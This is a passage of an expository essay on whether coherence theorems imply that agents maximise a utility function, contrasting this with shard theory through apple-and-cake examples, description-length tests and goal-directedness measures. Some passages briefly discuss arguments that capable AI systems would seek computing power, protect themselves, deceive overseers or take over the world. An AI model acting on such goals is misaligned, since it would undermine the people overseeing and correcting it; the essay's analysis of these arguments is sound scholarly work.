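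Ngo considered outcomes both as states and as histories in an example that Yudkowsky had used to illustrate incoherence. An agent pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. It ends up where it started, $150 poorer, in what decision theorists call a money pump. If the agent's preferences are over states, they are circular and the agent is incoherent. If they are over histories, it may simply like making the round trip. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky must have had states in mind.

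Whether the agent that packs an apple for the party and then swaps it for cake is coherent also depends on the definition. Before it leaves home, it prefers being at the party with an apple to being there with cake, and once it arrives it prefers the reverse. These preferences are incoherent if outcomes are states, but coherent if they are histories. A shard theorist who denies that such an agent has one utility function and a critic who insists that it does may both be right if they are using different definitions.

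Ngo found problems with defining outcomes as states of the world and with defining them as histories. Preferences over states exclude some sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world at any one moment doesn't contain enough information to tell whether that happened. Shah gave him another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or following rules also care about how a state came about. No coherence theorem requires preferences to be over states, and Ngo thought preferences over histories were a more plausible model of humans. But if preferences can be over histories, any observed sequence of actions is coherent, because some preferences would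 rank the history that occurred above all others.

Defining outcomes as states has further problems. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent, so we have to limit how much indifference we allow, and no theorem sets the limit. This also weakens Broome's second version of his test. If nothing makes one sequence of twitches better than another, the twitching robot should be indifferent between them, and then every sequence maximises its utility. Similarly, we can defend almost any action by supposing that the agent had strange beliefs about its consequences. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who comes back to San Francisco is older and remembers the journey. Even if you refuse an ice cream and accept it a second later, you accept it in a world where you remember refusing.

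We ignore these differences in everyday life because we know which ones people usually care about. Ngo concluded that the claim "highly optimised agents appear coherent" becomes interesting only if we add assumptions that the theorems don't cover. Outcomes must count as different when humans find the difference important, the agent's beliefs must be reasonable, and it must not be indifferent to too much. He preferred to drop formal coherence as a prediction and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment.

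A reader suggested keeping the claim by treating groups of histories as the outcomes. Two histories would belong to the same group if no optimisation process in our world, such as a training run, is likely to treat them differently. If a robot twitches according to a random list, nobody would have trained it to follow that exact list, so its history falls into the same group as histories with other twitches. No utility function over the groups can then single out the robot's behaviour. The reply, which Shah had already made in his essay, was that this grouping relies on facts about the people who build agents, so coherence theorems contribute little to the argument.

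Still, the suggestion gives a definite answer for the kitchen and the party. If reward followed apples in one and cake in the other, the training process treated the two places differently. The food-and-place pairs are then separate outcomes, even where Broome would call them the same, and the critic can define a utility function over them. This answer depends on the training history, which shard theorists also use to predict where an influence will be active.

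### A task that no reward for single steps fits

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually define reward on single steps, assigning a number to each state-action pair. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward of this kind. The agent's day out is an example with only two states and two actions.

Suppose the agent goes to the kitchen and then to the party, whatever it eats, and its task is to vary its diet. It succeeds if it eats an apple and then cake, or cake and then an apple, and it fails if it eats the same thing twice. Let r(kitchen, apple) be the reward for eating an apple in the kitchen, and so on for the other three pairs. The total rewards are:

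- apple, then cake: r(kitchen, apple) + r(party, cake)
- cake, then apple: r(kitchen, cake) + r(party, apple)
- apple both times: r(kitchen, apple) + r(party, apple)
- cake both times: r(kitchen, cake) + r(party, cake)

The first two totals add up to the sum of all four rewards, and so do the last two. If both successful plans scored higher than both failures, the first sum would be greater than the second, which is impossible. Discounting later rewards makes no difference, because it shrinks the party's rewards by the same factor in every plan.

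A table of rewards can always pick out one of the successful plans, but it can't rank both above both failures. We can fix this by defining outcomes more finely. A function over histories can give 1 to a varied day and 0 to a monotonous one. We could also add the agent's memory to the state, so that "at the party after an apple" and "at the party after cake" become different states, and then reward cake in the first and an apple in the second. The critic can still find a utility function, but the example shows that the choice of outcomes is more than notation, because the claim that an agent maximises some reward over single steps can be false, even if the states include the place.

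### Resources and choices not made

Some defenders of coherence theorems accept that every system maximises a utility function over histories but deny that this matters. One critic of Shah's essay argued that the theorems turn a notion of resources and outcomes into a notion of maximising, and that they look empty only if you pick an uninteresting notion of outcomes. Real systems have limited resources. Even an *E. coli* bacterium has to use its energy efficiently as it swims in search of food, and a theorem about efficient energy use makes predictions about the bacterium that could be wrong.

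Shah largely agreed. If we assume that the agent doesn't care how it uses its resources, but does care about other things that resources can affect, then the theorems tell us something about its behaviour. He objected to people who draw conclusions from only the assumption that a system is intelligent.

Deciding what counts as a resource doesn't by itself settle the argument about shards. Suppose the agent pays a coin to swap cake for an apple whenever it is in the kitchen, and a coin to swap the apple for cake whenever it is at a party. If only coins and foods matter, the agent loses two coins on every round trip and ends up with the same food it started with. If food at a party and food in the kitchen are different goods, it has paid two coins for two better meals. So to judge whether the agent is wasting coins, we also need to know whether the context is part of the outcome.

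The same critic added that the theorems have content when we know what an agent would choose in every situation, including those that never come up. They then exclude many possible patterns of choice. Ten histories make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, ways of choosing one from each pair. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of these are transitive. An agent that chose at random would have about a one in ten million chance of making transitive choices.

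However, the 0-and-1 function already covers what a policy would do in every situation, and it fits every policy. The 45 choices can rule something out only if a history counts as the same outcome whichever history it is paired with, and Dreier objected that it never does. With people that objection is hard to avoid, because someone who has lived through one history remembers it when making the next choice. With software, researchers can restart the system from the same state for each pair, removing differences in date and memory. The alternative still differs from pair to pair, so a determined critic could still say that the system, like Herb, cares about that.

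### Utilities over one's own actions

The essay that objected to treating baskets of goods as the natural kind of preference also uses fine-grained outcomes to argue against a claim about AI. The claim is that useful AI systems will not be exploitable, so they will maximise a utility function, and so they will try to take over the world. The author rejects the last step because a utility function can be about the agent's own actions as well as the state of the world.

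A trading system might care only about profit. We can define a second system whose utility is 1 when it does what the first would do in the same situation, and 0 otherwise. It will be exactly as successful as the first. If it instead gets 1 for copying the first system's legal trades and for making no trade when the first would break the law, it still maximises a utility function, but it gives up profit to stay within the law. Similarly, a utility function over histories could favour never being the first to cheat a partner in repeated dealings. An agent might also avoid exploitation by refusing any action that, together with its earlier ones, would complete a losing series of trades, and it could follow that rule without having preferences over every possible state of the world.

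In the shard dispute, calling context-dependent values a utility function therefore doesn't show that they behave like a desire for some final state of the world. "Copy the profitable trade, unless it is illegal" is both a context-dependent value and a utility function over actions. The essay's other example is a chess program that plays far better than any human but considers only legal moves, so it never tries to win by hacking its way out of the game.

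The author doesn't claim that such agents are easy to make. The law-abiding trader copies a profit-maximising one, so somebody would have to build the profit-maximiser first, and if it were capable enough, it might do its damage before anyone could train the copy. Feedback is also a problem, because a firm can count a trader's profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

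## Utility functions as short descriptions that predict

One can accept that every policy fits some utility function and still think that some utility functions are far more informative than others. On this middle position, we should say an agent has a utility function only if the function is shorter than a list of what the agent does, or predicts its new choices better than other descriptions do. A set of context-dependent values is one such description, and it may work better than a utility function for some agents but not others.

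### Dennett's stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly.

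Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity really has beliefs and desires. He used the strategy on people, clams, chess computers and even thermostats. He thought it useless for a lectern because, as the blog essay *The Intentional Stance* (2014) recounts, ascribing purposes to a lectern adds nothing to our power to predict it. The essay criticises him for making belief depend partly on an observer's success and partly on objective limits to that success. Robert Nozick raised a similar worry by imagining Martians clever enough to follow every particle on Wall Street, who wouldn't need the intentional stance to predict us. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett considers these Martians.

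In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, sending a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if we send it dot by dot. If the picture consists of ten rows that alternate ten black dots with ten white ones, a short instruction is enough, and if a few dots are wrong, we can add a list of exceptions. As the errors multiply, that list grows until the description is no shorter than 900 bits.

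He also explained why naming the picture "F" and sending one letter doesn't really shorten the description. The receiver has to know which picture each name stands for, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names 900 bits long. The 0-and-1 function has the same problem. "Give 1 to whatever the policy does" is short only because it leaves out the policy, and the full function has to include everything the policy does.

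### Fernandez's reply to Shah

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez used description length to answer Shah. He accepted Shah's point about the twitching robot but thought it missed a connection. Suppose you want to send someone a program that predicts the robot. It could print "twitch" over and over, or it could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every movement, and pick the movement that scores highest on a function giving 1 to the consequences of twitching. The second program would be much longer and would predict no better.

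It is much easier to predict a chess program's moves by asking what you would do if you wanted to win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser of expected utility. He also gave an observer-relative version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if modelling it this way is your best means of predicting it. He expected most systems more intelligent than us to be goal-directed, and thus to seek computing power and protect themselves, but he left the argument for that to another essay.

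Shah replied that he had suggested much the same idea himself, and that it helps explain what people mean by "goal-directed". He denied that it could support an argument about dangerous AI, because the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand a laptop best by imagining that it is pursuing a goal, but they shouldn't worry that laptops will take over the world. This objection counts against Fernandez's observer-relative version, but it is weaker against the version about the shortest program, which doesn't depend on what the laptop's owner knows.

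Another reader noted that a mouse is goal-directed but harmless, so danger must depend on how powerful an optimiser our best model of the system is. According to a further comment, to find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out its behaviour and compare it with that of many possible maximisers, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

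### A goal or a fixed rule

Program lengths are hard to calculate, but we can use probabilities instead. If a model assigns probability p to the observed behaviour, we can use the model to record it in about log₂(1/p) bits, so behaviour with a probability of 1/8 takes about three bits. A model that makes the behaviour more probable gives a shorter record.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used this to compare two kinds of model. A device follows a fixed rule from what it has seen and done to what it does next. An agent has a goal and takes the best action for reaching it. Both can make errors. The authors start with even odds between the two kinds and apply Bayes' rule:

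P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over all the rules or goals under consideration, and over all rates of error.

We can apply their formulas to the apple-and-cake agent. Suppose we watch it four times in the kitchen, where it always takes the apple, and four times at parties, where it always takes the cake. The device model allows a separate tendency for each place and treats every strength of tendency as equally likely beforehand. Under this model, four apples in the kitchen and four cakes at parties each have probability 1/5, so the whole record has probability 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25.

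For the agent model, we first consider only two goals, "apple over cake" and "cake over apple". Each goal explains four of the eight choices and has to treat the others as errors. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the formula for a record of T choices, k of which suit the goal, is

P = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T. Here that is 1/(9 × 70), or 1/630. The device model is ahead by 25 to 1, so we would conclude that the agent has no goal and merely reacts.

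Now we add the two rankings that change with the place. The one that matches the agent explains all eight choices and gives them a probability of 1/9. Its reverse, cake in kitchens and apples at parties, also gives them 1/9, because the model allows for an agent that errs every time. Averaged over the four goals, the probability is about 1/18, which puts the agent model slightly ahead of the device model because it has one error rate instead of two. So whether the behaviour looks goal-directed depends on whether we allow goals that change with the place.

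Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's path themselves and then compared the models. The table shows their results converted to bits.

| What the triangle did | Fixed rule | One goal | Goal that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | |
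| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | 93 | 133 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | |

With four possible directions, a plain list takes two bits per step. Listing the circles would take 50 bits, so the fixed rule saves about half and the goal saves nothing. Neither model saves anything on the random path, which takes 200 bits to list.

The path with two balloons matters most for shard theory. A single fixed goal described it worse than a rule with no goals did, while a model whose goal could change at any step described it much better than either. Anyone who required an agent to have one goal throughout would have concluded that this triangle wasn't an agent. But this is one path that the authors made up, and their model didn't explain why the goal changed. Shard theory should be able to explain the change by specifying which surroundings activate which goal.

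Orseau and colleagues also discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves from the current board position without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" describes it very briefly. By this test it counts as having a utility function, although, like the machine that grabs the reddest food, it calculates no utilities.

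### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a score for how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For every level of success at the goal, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it. The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does, minus the accuracy of random guessing.

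Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability (using natural logarithms) is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it. They accept this because both mice are clearly responding to the cheese.

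If the apple-and-cake agent is in the kitchen on four occasions out of five, it takes the apple 80% of the time. A utility function over foods alone can't distinguish the places, so its best prediction is an 80% chance of an apple everywhere. The score is 0.19, the same as for the wavering mouse, although this agent never wavers. If it visits the two places equally often, the score falls to zero. The agent's policy is the same in both cases, so the score changes only because of how often we observe it in each place. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment.

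If the utility function can also depend on the place, the agent scores 0.69 however often it visits each place. The authors recommend a similar step for systems that follow instructions, because we can fully appreciate how goal-directed these systems are only if the utility function can depend on the instruction. However, adding variables can never lower the score, since any function of the food is also a function of the food and the place. At the extreme, they point out, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the function can depend on the agent's own actions. For the same reason, they say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. They avoid the problem by leaving a system's actions out of the function, and they mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative.

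Their experiments used a small grid with a cliff, a target and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They also enlarged the target from one square to four and gave the agent the best policy for each version. Its score for the intended goal fell, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence of trying. But the best score across many utility functions stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like an agent that wanted only those. A goal that predicts well in one environment can therefore be narrower than the one the agent was built to pursue.

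Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this is a general problem. We can't easily tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The same goes for our agent, since "wants cake at parties" and "wants whatever the other guests are eating" predict the same thing until a host serves fruit. They also imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, where every path is equally good for getting cheese and random wandering looks the same as pursuing it. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but they reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so every behaviour would be equally goal-directed. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

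The maze without cheese is a weak objection if MEG measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it does. A mouse's behavior gives no evidence about whether it is pursuing cheese when its choices can't affect whether it gets any. The problem of narrow and broad goals is harder, but researchers can reduce it by changing one feature at a time, for instance by sending the agent to a party with only fruit. Settling the dispute about shards doesn't require what Rajcic and Søgaard say we can't have. We only have to ask whether a utility function or a set of shards fits the same agent better.

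Lack of ability is another complication, because a system that keeps failing may be incapable rather than uninterested. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the system's internal states as well as its behaviour. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) used a behavioural approach. They measured what a model can do in controlled tests, then compared its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities.

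### Why simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes

The main obstacle to inferring an agent's values from the shortest description of its behavior is a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. They ask whether we can infer the right pair from the policy the two produce together, and they make this as easy as possible by assuming that we already know the whole policy.

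Their argument starts from the fact that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For instance, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So even if we knew everything an agent would do, we couldn't rule out any reward function without assuming something about how the agent plans.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate, but no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. This is because a short extra program can recover the policy from any pair by running the planner on the reward function. For example, if the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and recovering it from a pair adds at most 20, every compatible pair takes at least 980 bits.

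Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three silly pairs directly from the policy. The first has a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that always outputs the policy. The second rewards each action the policy takes, much as in the 0-and-1 construction, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The third negates that reward function, and its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Each pair takes only slightly more bits to describe than the policy, at most 1,020 in the example, and all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

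The same reversal works if we start from the true account of someone's desires and biases. We could flip the sign of every reward and have the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best. The result would predict identical behaviour and be almost exactly as short, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether the person wants what they pursue or hates it and is perfectly bad at avoiding it. This reversal also appeared in the apple-and-cake calculation, where the opposite ranking got a probability of 1/9 too.

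The last step is less rigorous, and the authors call it a conjecture. They argue that the account we would recognise as right is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to record which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and within one person over time, so the policy doesn't determine them. If the conjecture is true, preferring simple accounts will lead us away from the right one.

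People can judge each other's desires, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions and argue that we can't have learned them from observation alone.

We can still use short descriptions to predict behaviour, since all the compatible pairs make the same predictions. The result matters when we call part of the description the agent's values. We could say that the apple-and-cake agent's values change with the place, that it always wants to eat healthily but gives in to pressure at parties, or that it always wants cake but is too self-conscious to have any at home. The first description puts the context in the reward function, and the other two put it in the planner. Shard theorists and their critics usually agree on the first, but neither the agent's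 behaviour nor the length of the description requires that choice. The choice makes a practical difference if the agent becomes better at getting what it wants, since an agent that was only giving in to pressure would presumably stop taking the cake.

### One function with context terms, or several shards

The test gives a tie for the eight choices we watched. A critic can use one ranking that depends on the place, and a shard theorist can use an influence for each place. If both descriptions allow a single error rate, they give every possible record the same probability, so the critic is right in this case that they differ only in words.

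The two descriptions make different predictions when the agent chooses in the kitchen what it will eat at a party, as in the earlier packing example. The critic's function predicts cake, and the shard description predicts an apple if only the kitchen's influence counts. Suppose we also watch the agent pack for a party four times, and it packs an apple each time. The shard description now matches all twelve choices and gives the record a probability of 1/13. The utility function matches only eight and gives the record a probability of 1/(13 × 495), or 1/6,435. The four packed meals therefore move the odds from even to 495 to 1 in favour of the shard description. If the agent had packed cake each time, the odds would be 495 to 1 in favour of the utility function.

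The critic can again add the place of packing to the outcome, but this can make the description longer, which counts against it on this test. With ten places to pack in and ten to eat in, there are a hundred combinations, and a separate ranking of apple and cake for each takes a hundred bits. Ten bits are enough if only one of the two places matters. If it is the place of eating, the short description is a utility function over food and place of eating. If it is the place of packing, the short description is a list of influences that depend on where the agent is now.

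Real agents probably fall between these cases. If an agent takes cake wherever there is company, a utility function with one extra term for company covers all ten places. Unlike a set of shards, that function may need no further rule to predict what the agent packs when a party is uncertain. But if the agent's preferences change in a different way with each new combination of surroundings, the critic has to keep adding terms, and a few influences with a good rule for combining them could be a shorter description.

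Shards could also shorten the description of long records in which the agent's goals change often. In Orseau and colleagues' model, it takes about eight bits to describe a change of goal at step 50. A rule linking changes to the surroundings has to be stated only once, so a 40-bit rule would start to save space after about five changes. To check that such a rule wasn't just made up afterwards, researchers would need to fit both descriptions to some contexts and compare their predictions in others. The most useful data would include choices that affect later contexts, and tests that vary one feature of the surroundings at a time.

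All these lengths depend on the language we write the descriptions in. "Sociable" might be a basic word in one language and take a page to define in another. But one programming language can run programs written in another if we add an interpreter, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages never differ in length by more than the length of an interpreter, which is the same whatever we are describing. Fernandez relied on this when he said that people using different languages would disagree about goal-directedness only up to a constant.

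That constant can still be large. On the forum LessWrong, the commenters keith_wynroe and dxu disagreed about how much it matters. dxu argued that almost all languages a physical system could use will agree on which goals are natural. For example, a rule about one's own conduct can in principle be rewritten as a goal about the entire history of the universe, but that goal would take an astronomical number of bits in any such language. keith_wynroe replied that the interpreter's length is only an upper limit, and that differences below it can still lead people to very different expectations.

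Orseau and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. If running time isn't counted, a device can contain an interpreter that runs any agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description. They suggested counting running time as well, but then almost everything might look like an agent, because their agents could work out the best action without using any. They therefore proposed doubling the length counted for each goal. Someone has to choose a penalty like that, and a different choice could change the verdict in close cases.

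Replacing a hundred-bit table with a ten-bit rule saves little compared with the length of an interpreter, which might be thousands of bits. Two people using different languages could therefore look at the same few meals and reasonably disagree about whether the agent has shards. More evidence would reduce the disagreement, since the interpreter stays the same length while the record grows. If we watched 1,200 choices in the same proportions as the twelve above, the shard description would be about 1,100 bits shorter.

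## What is represented inside and what causes the choice

A short description can predict an agent's choices well and still be wrong about how the agent makes them. Defenders of shard theory can therefore grant that any agent's choices can be described by some utility function, and reply that their claim is about what the agent represents internally and which of those representations cause its choices.

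### Two machines with the same table

Suppose an engineer builds two machines, and both take the apple in the kitchen and the cake at the party.

The scoring machine stores a number for each food in each place. As before, these are 3 for an apple in the kitchen, 2 for cake in the kitchen, 1 for an apple at a party and 4 for cake at a party. It also stores a value of 0.4 for each coin it owns. To choose, it works out where it will be eating, averages the numbers if the place is uncertain, and takes the option with the highest total.

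The trigger machine has two circuits and stores no numbers for outcomes. Kitchen appliances switch on one circuit, which pushes the machine's arm towards apples, and guests switch on the other, which pushes it towards cake. Each appliance or guest in view adds one unit of push, and the arm moves in the direction of the stronger push.

In ordinary kitchens and at ordinary parties, nobody could tell the machines apart by watching them. Four experiments could separate them.

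One experiment is to hold a party in a kitchen. With five guests and three appliances in view, the trigger machine takes the cake by 5 to 3. If three of the guests step behind a screen, it takes the apple by 3 to 2, although the party is still going on. The scoring machine has no number for a party in a kitchen, so suppose it treats the scene as a gamble between being at a party and being in a kitchen. It then takes the cake whenever it estimates the chance of a party at more than one in four, and hiding guests can change its choice only by changing that estimate. It also switches from packing an apple to packing cake at one in four, so the result of either experiment predicts the result of the other. The trigger machine's results aren't linked in this way, because it packs in a kitchen with no guests in view and so always packs an apple.

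We could also ask what each machine would pay to get to a party. The best meal in the kitchen is worth 3 to the scoring machine and the best meal at a party is worth 4, so it will pay two coins, which cost it 0.8, but not three, which cost it 1.2. Only a choice between the two places shows how its kitchen numbers compare with its party numbers. If we added 10 to both kitchen numbers, the machine would still take the apple in the kitchen and the cake at the party, and it would still switch its packing at one in four. But it would never pay to leave the kitchen, because the apple there would now be worth 13. The trigger machine will stay where it is unless it has another circuit that responds to invitations, in which case the price it pays depends on the strength of that circuit, not on the food.

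Next, we could damage the machines. Overwriting the scoring machine's 4 with a 0 changes three kinds of decision. The machine now takes the apple at parties, packs an apple whatever the odds, and won't pay for the trip. If we cut the trigger machine's party circuit, it doesn't take any food at parties but behaves normally in the kitchen. If its invitation circuit still works, it will keep paying to attend parties where it eats nothing.

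The last experiment is to retrain each machine in one place only. The engineer penalises cake at parties until both machines take the apple there. If the training lowers the scoring machine's number for cake at a party to below 1, the machine also stops paying to go. In the trigger machine, the training weakens the party circuit but leaves the invitation circuit alone, so the machine still pays. But if the scoring machine works out its numbers from shared features, such as how sweet and how healthy each food is, retraining at parties could also change what it does in the kitchen.

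A critic could still fit a utility function to the trigger machine, even if the machine pays for parties and then doesn't eat, but only after seeing what it does.

### Economists on whether the inside matters

The engineer could keep adding circuits to the trigger machine until it chose exactly as the scoring machine does in every situation. Economists have long disagreed about whether any remaining difference would matter to them. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". They held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. They also held that a theory should ideally represent people as maximising something. For their purposes, the two machines would have the same utility function, and any other difference between them would be irrelevant.

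Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They think Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Dietrich and List also see no reason to fix the evidence in advance, since sciences keep finding new ways to observe things, and economists could use what people say about their choices as well as the choices themselves. They don't accept that a theory of choice must involve maximising, and think we have to find out whether people maximise a single function. Kant made a similar assumption, that space had to be Euclidean, and Einstein's theory showed that it doesn't.

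Their positive argument starts from how other sciences decide what exists. If our best theory of a subject requires something to exist, we provisionally believe that it does, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Our best theories of choice require something that plays the role of preferences and beliefs, so we should provisionally believe in them.

This argument supports the shard theorist's claim that the disagreement is real, but it doesn't settle who is right. We should believe that an agent has whatever the best theory of that agent includes, whether that is one utility function or several influences that different surroundings activate.

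Dietrich and List illustrate the problem with a version of Sen's polite guest. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. He may have a complicated ranking of apples that depends on which others are offered, which is how a critic of shard theory would describe him. Or he may like big apples but follow a norm of politeness that stops him from taking the biggest. Both theories imply the same choices among apples, but Dietrich and List hold that one can be right and the other wrong. The theories predict different answers if the guest honestly explains his choices, and they may predict different choices in situations nobody has observed yet.

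They don't conclude that economists should study neurons instead. If a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the food moves to the living room, we only have to change the belief in our explanation, whereas an explanation that traced the cat's nerve signals would need an overwhelming amount of new work. So on their view an agent could have a utility function even if no single part of it stores the numbers.

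Behaviourists can answer without denying that minds exist. Clarke points out in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics* that what a discipline ought to study depends on what it is ultimately trying to learn. An economist who only wants to know what someone would pick from each menu might do better to watch her choose than to study her psychology. That answer is reasonable for shopping but weaker for AI systems, because people who worry about them mostly want to know what they would do in situations where nobody has watched them yet.

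Richard Ngo raised the problem for AI in a reply to Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Grace had argued that an agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, so making sense of its behaviour doesn't show that it is coherent. Ngo accepted that a purely behavioural account is inadequate because it fits every agent, but objected that Grace hadn't said what the internal preferences are, and that where she came closest, she defined them by behaviour again. He compared utility to the health points of characters in a game, who die when their points run out. Another reader replied that theorems about health points would be a great advance if they helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said health points would mislead anyone trying to design an artificial liver, because they aren't well defined at the level of cells and tissues. He thought people who use utilities to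 reason about the design of AI systems are making the same mistake.

### What would count as a utility function inside

Clarke describes, and later criticises, a philosophical theory called functionalism that partly answers Ngo. According to functionalism, a person has certain utilities if something inside her plays the right causal role. His example is Eve, who gives utility 100 to hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 to hearing a Beyoncé song, and who thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. One gamble gives her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.25 · 80 + 0.75 · 100 = 95. The reverse gamble has an expected utility of 0.25 · 100 + 0.75 · 80 = 85. She therefore ranks the certainty of Aerosmith first, then the first gamble, then the reverse gamble, then the certainty of Beyoncé.

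So far, the numbers could be a summary of Eve's choices. The functionalist adds that if whatever holds the 80 held 120 instead, and nothing else changed, her whole ranking would reverse. The certainty of Beyoncé would be worth 120, the reverse gamble 115, the original gamble 105 and the certainty of Aerosmith still 100.

On the mechanistic reading, an agent has a utility function if it computes a quantity on a common scale for different kinds of outcome, and changing that quantity changes its choices. The scoring machine meets both conditions. The trigger machine does compare its pushes, since the arm can only go one way, but each push is for a movement and exists only while its cues are in view, so no push represents the cake at a party the machine hasn't reached. A machine that could rate only larger and smaller slices of cake would have a scale but no way to weigh cake against coins or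 company. A machine that displayed an accurate number for each option while something else moved its arm would also fail, because changing the number would not change its choices.

Clarke shows that these requirements are too easy to meet unless we restrict what counts as a quantity. We could label the set of all internal states the trigger machine ever enters at parties "cake is worth 4 and an apple is worth 1", and the set of its kitchen states "an apple is worth 3 and cake is worth 2". The machine would then always take the food with the higher labeled worth. If the engineer forced it from a party state into a kitchen state, its choice would change to match the new label. These labels would give it a utility function, but saying it has one would tell us no more than a list of what it does in each situation.

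Clarke considers requiring that a real quantity could, at least in principle, take values other than its actual one, and that the states that make it up lie in the same part of the brain. He thinks economists will find both requirements uncomfortable, because both would commit them to risky claims about people. If a voter's utilities can be set to any value, some intervention on her brain would make her rank centrists first, then neo-Nazis, free-market liberals, Stalinists, greens and social democrats. Clarke finds it implausible that anyone is so malleable.

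People who study artificial networks have less reason to avoid such claims, because they can intervene and see what happens. The labels on the trigger machine fail that kind of test. The engineer can push the machine from one collection of states to the other, but no edit raises only the worth of party cake and so changes what the machine eats, what it packs and how much it will pay to travel.

### Common-currency value in the brain

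Economists usually avoid saying whether people compute utilities. In 1953, Milton Friedman compared people to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he understood the geometry. Many neuroscientists, however, have assumed that the brain gives each option a value on one scale, a "common currency", and then compares the values. Their main evidence is that the activity of many neurons, especially in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, rises and falls with how much an animal or person values what is on offer.

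In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argue that the brain may not compute values by default. They define value as a single number that reflects an item's worth, applies to goods of any type, and belongs to the item itself, not only to its comparison with others. This is close to the scoring machine's number, and they doubt that neural recordings show anything like it.

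In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons that seemed to encode value responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. If the neurons had encoded a fixed value for each item, their response would have stayed the same. Defenders of a common currency can reply that neurons have a maximum firing rate, so they may adjust their range to the options on offer. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad also found responses in 2008 that were more stable across contexts. Hayden and Niv answer that most findings show dependence on the alternatives, and that a signal of relative preference is the simpler explanation. Such a signal would come after a comparison, so the brain couldn't use it to make that comparison.

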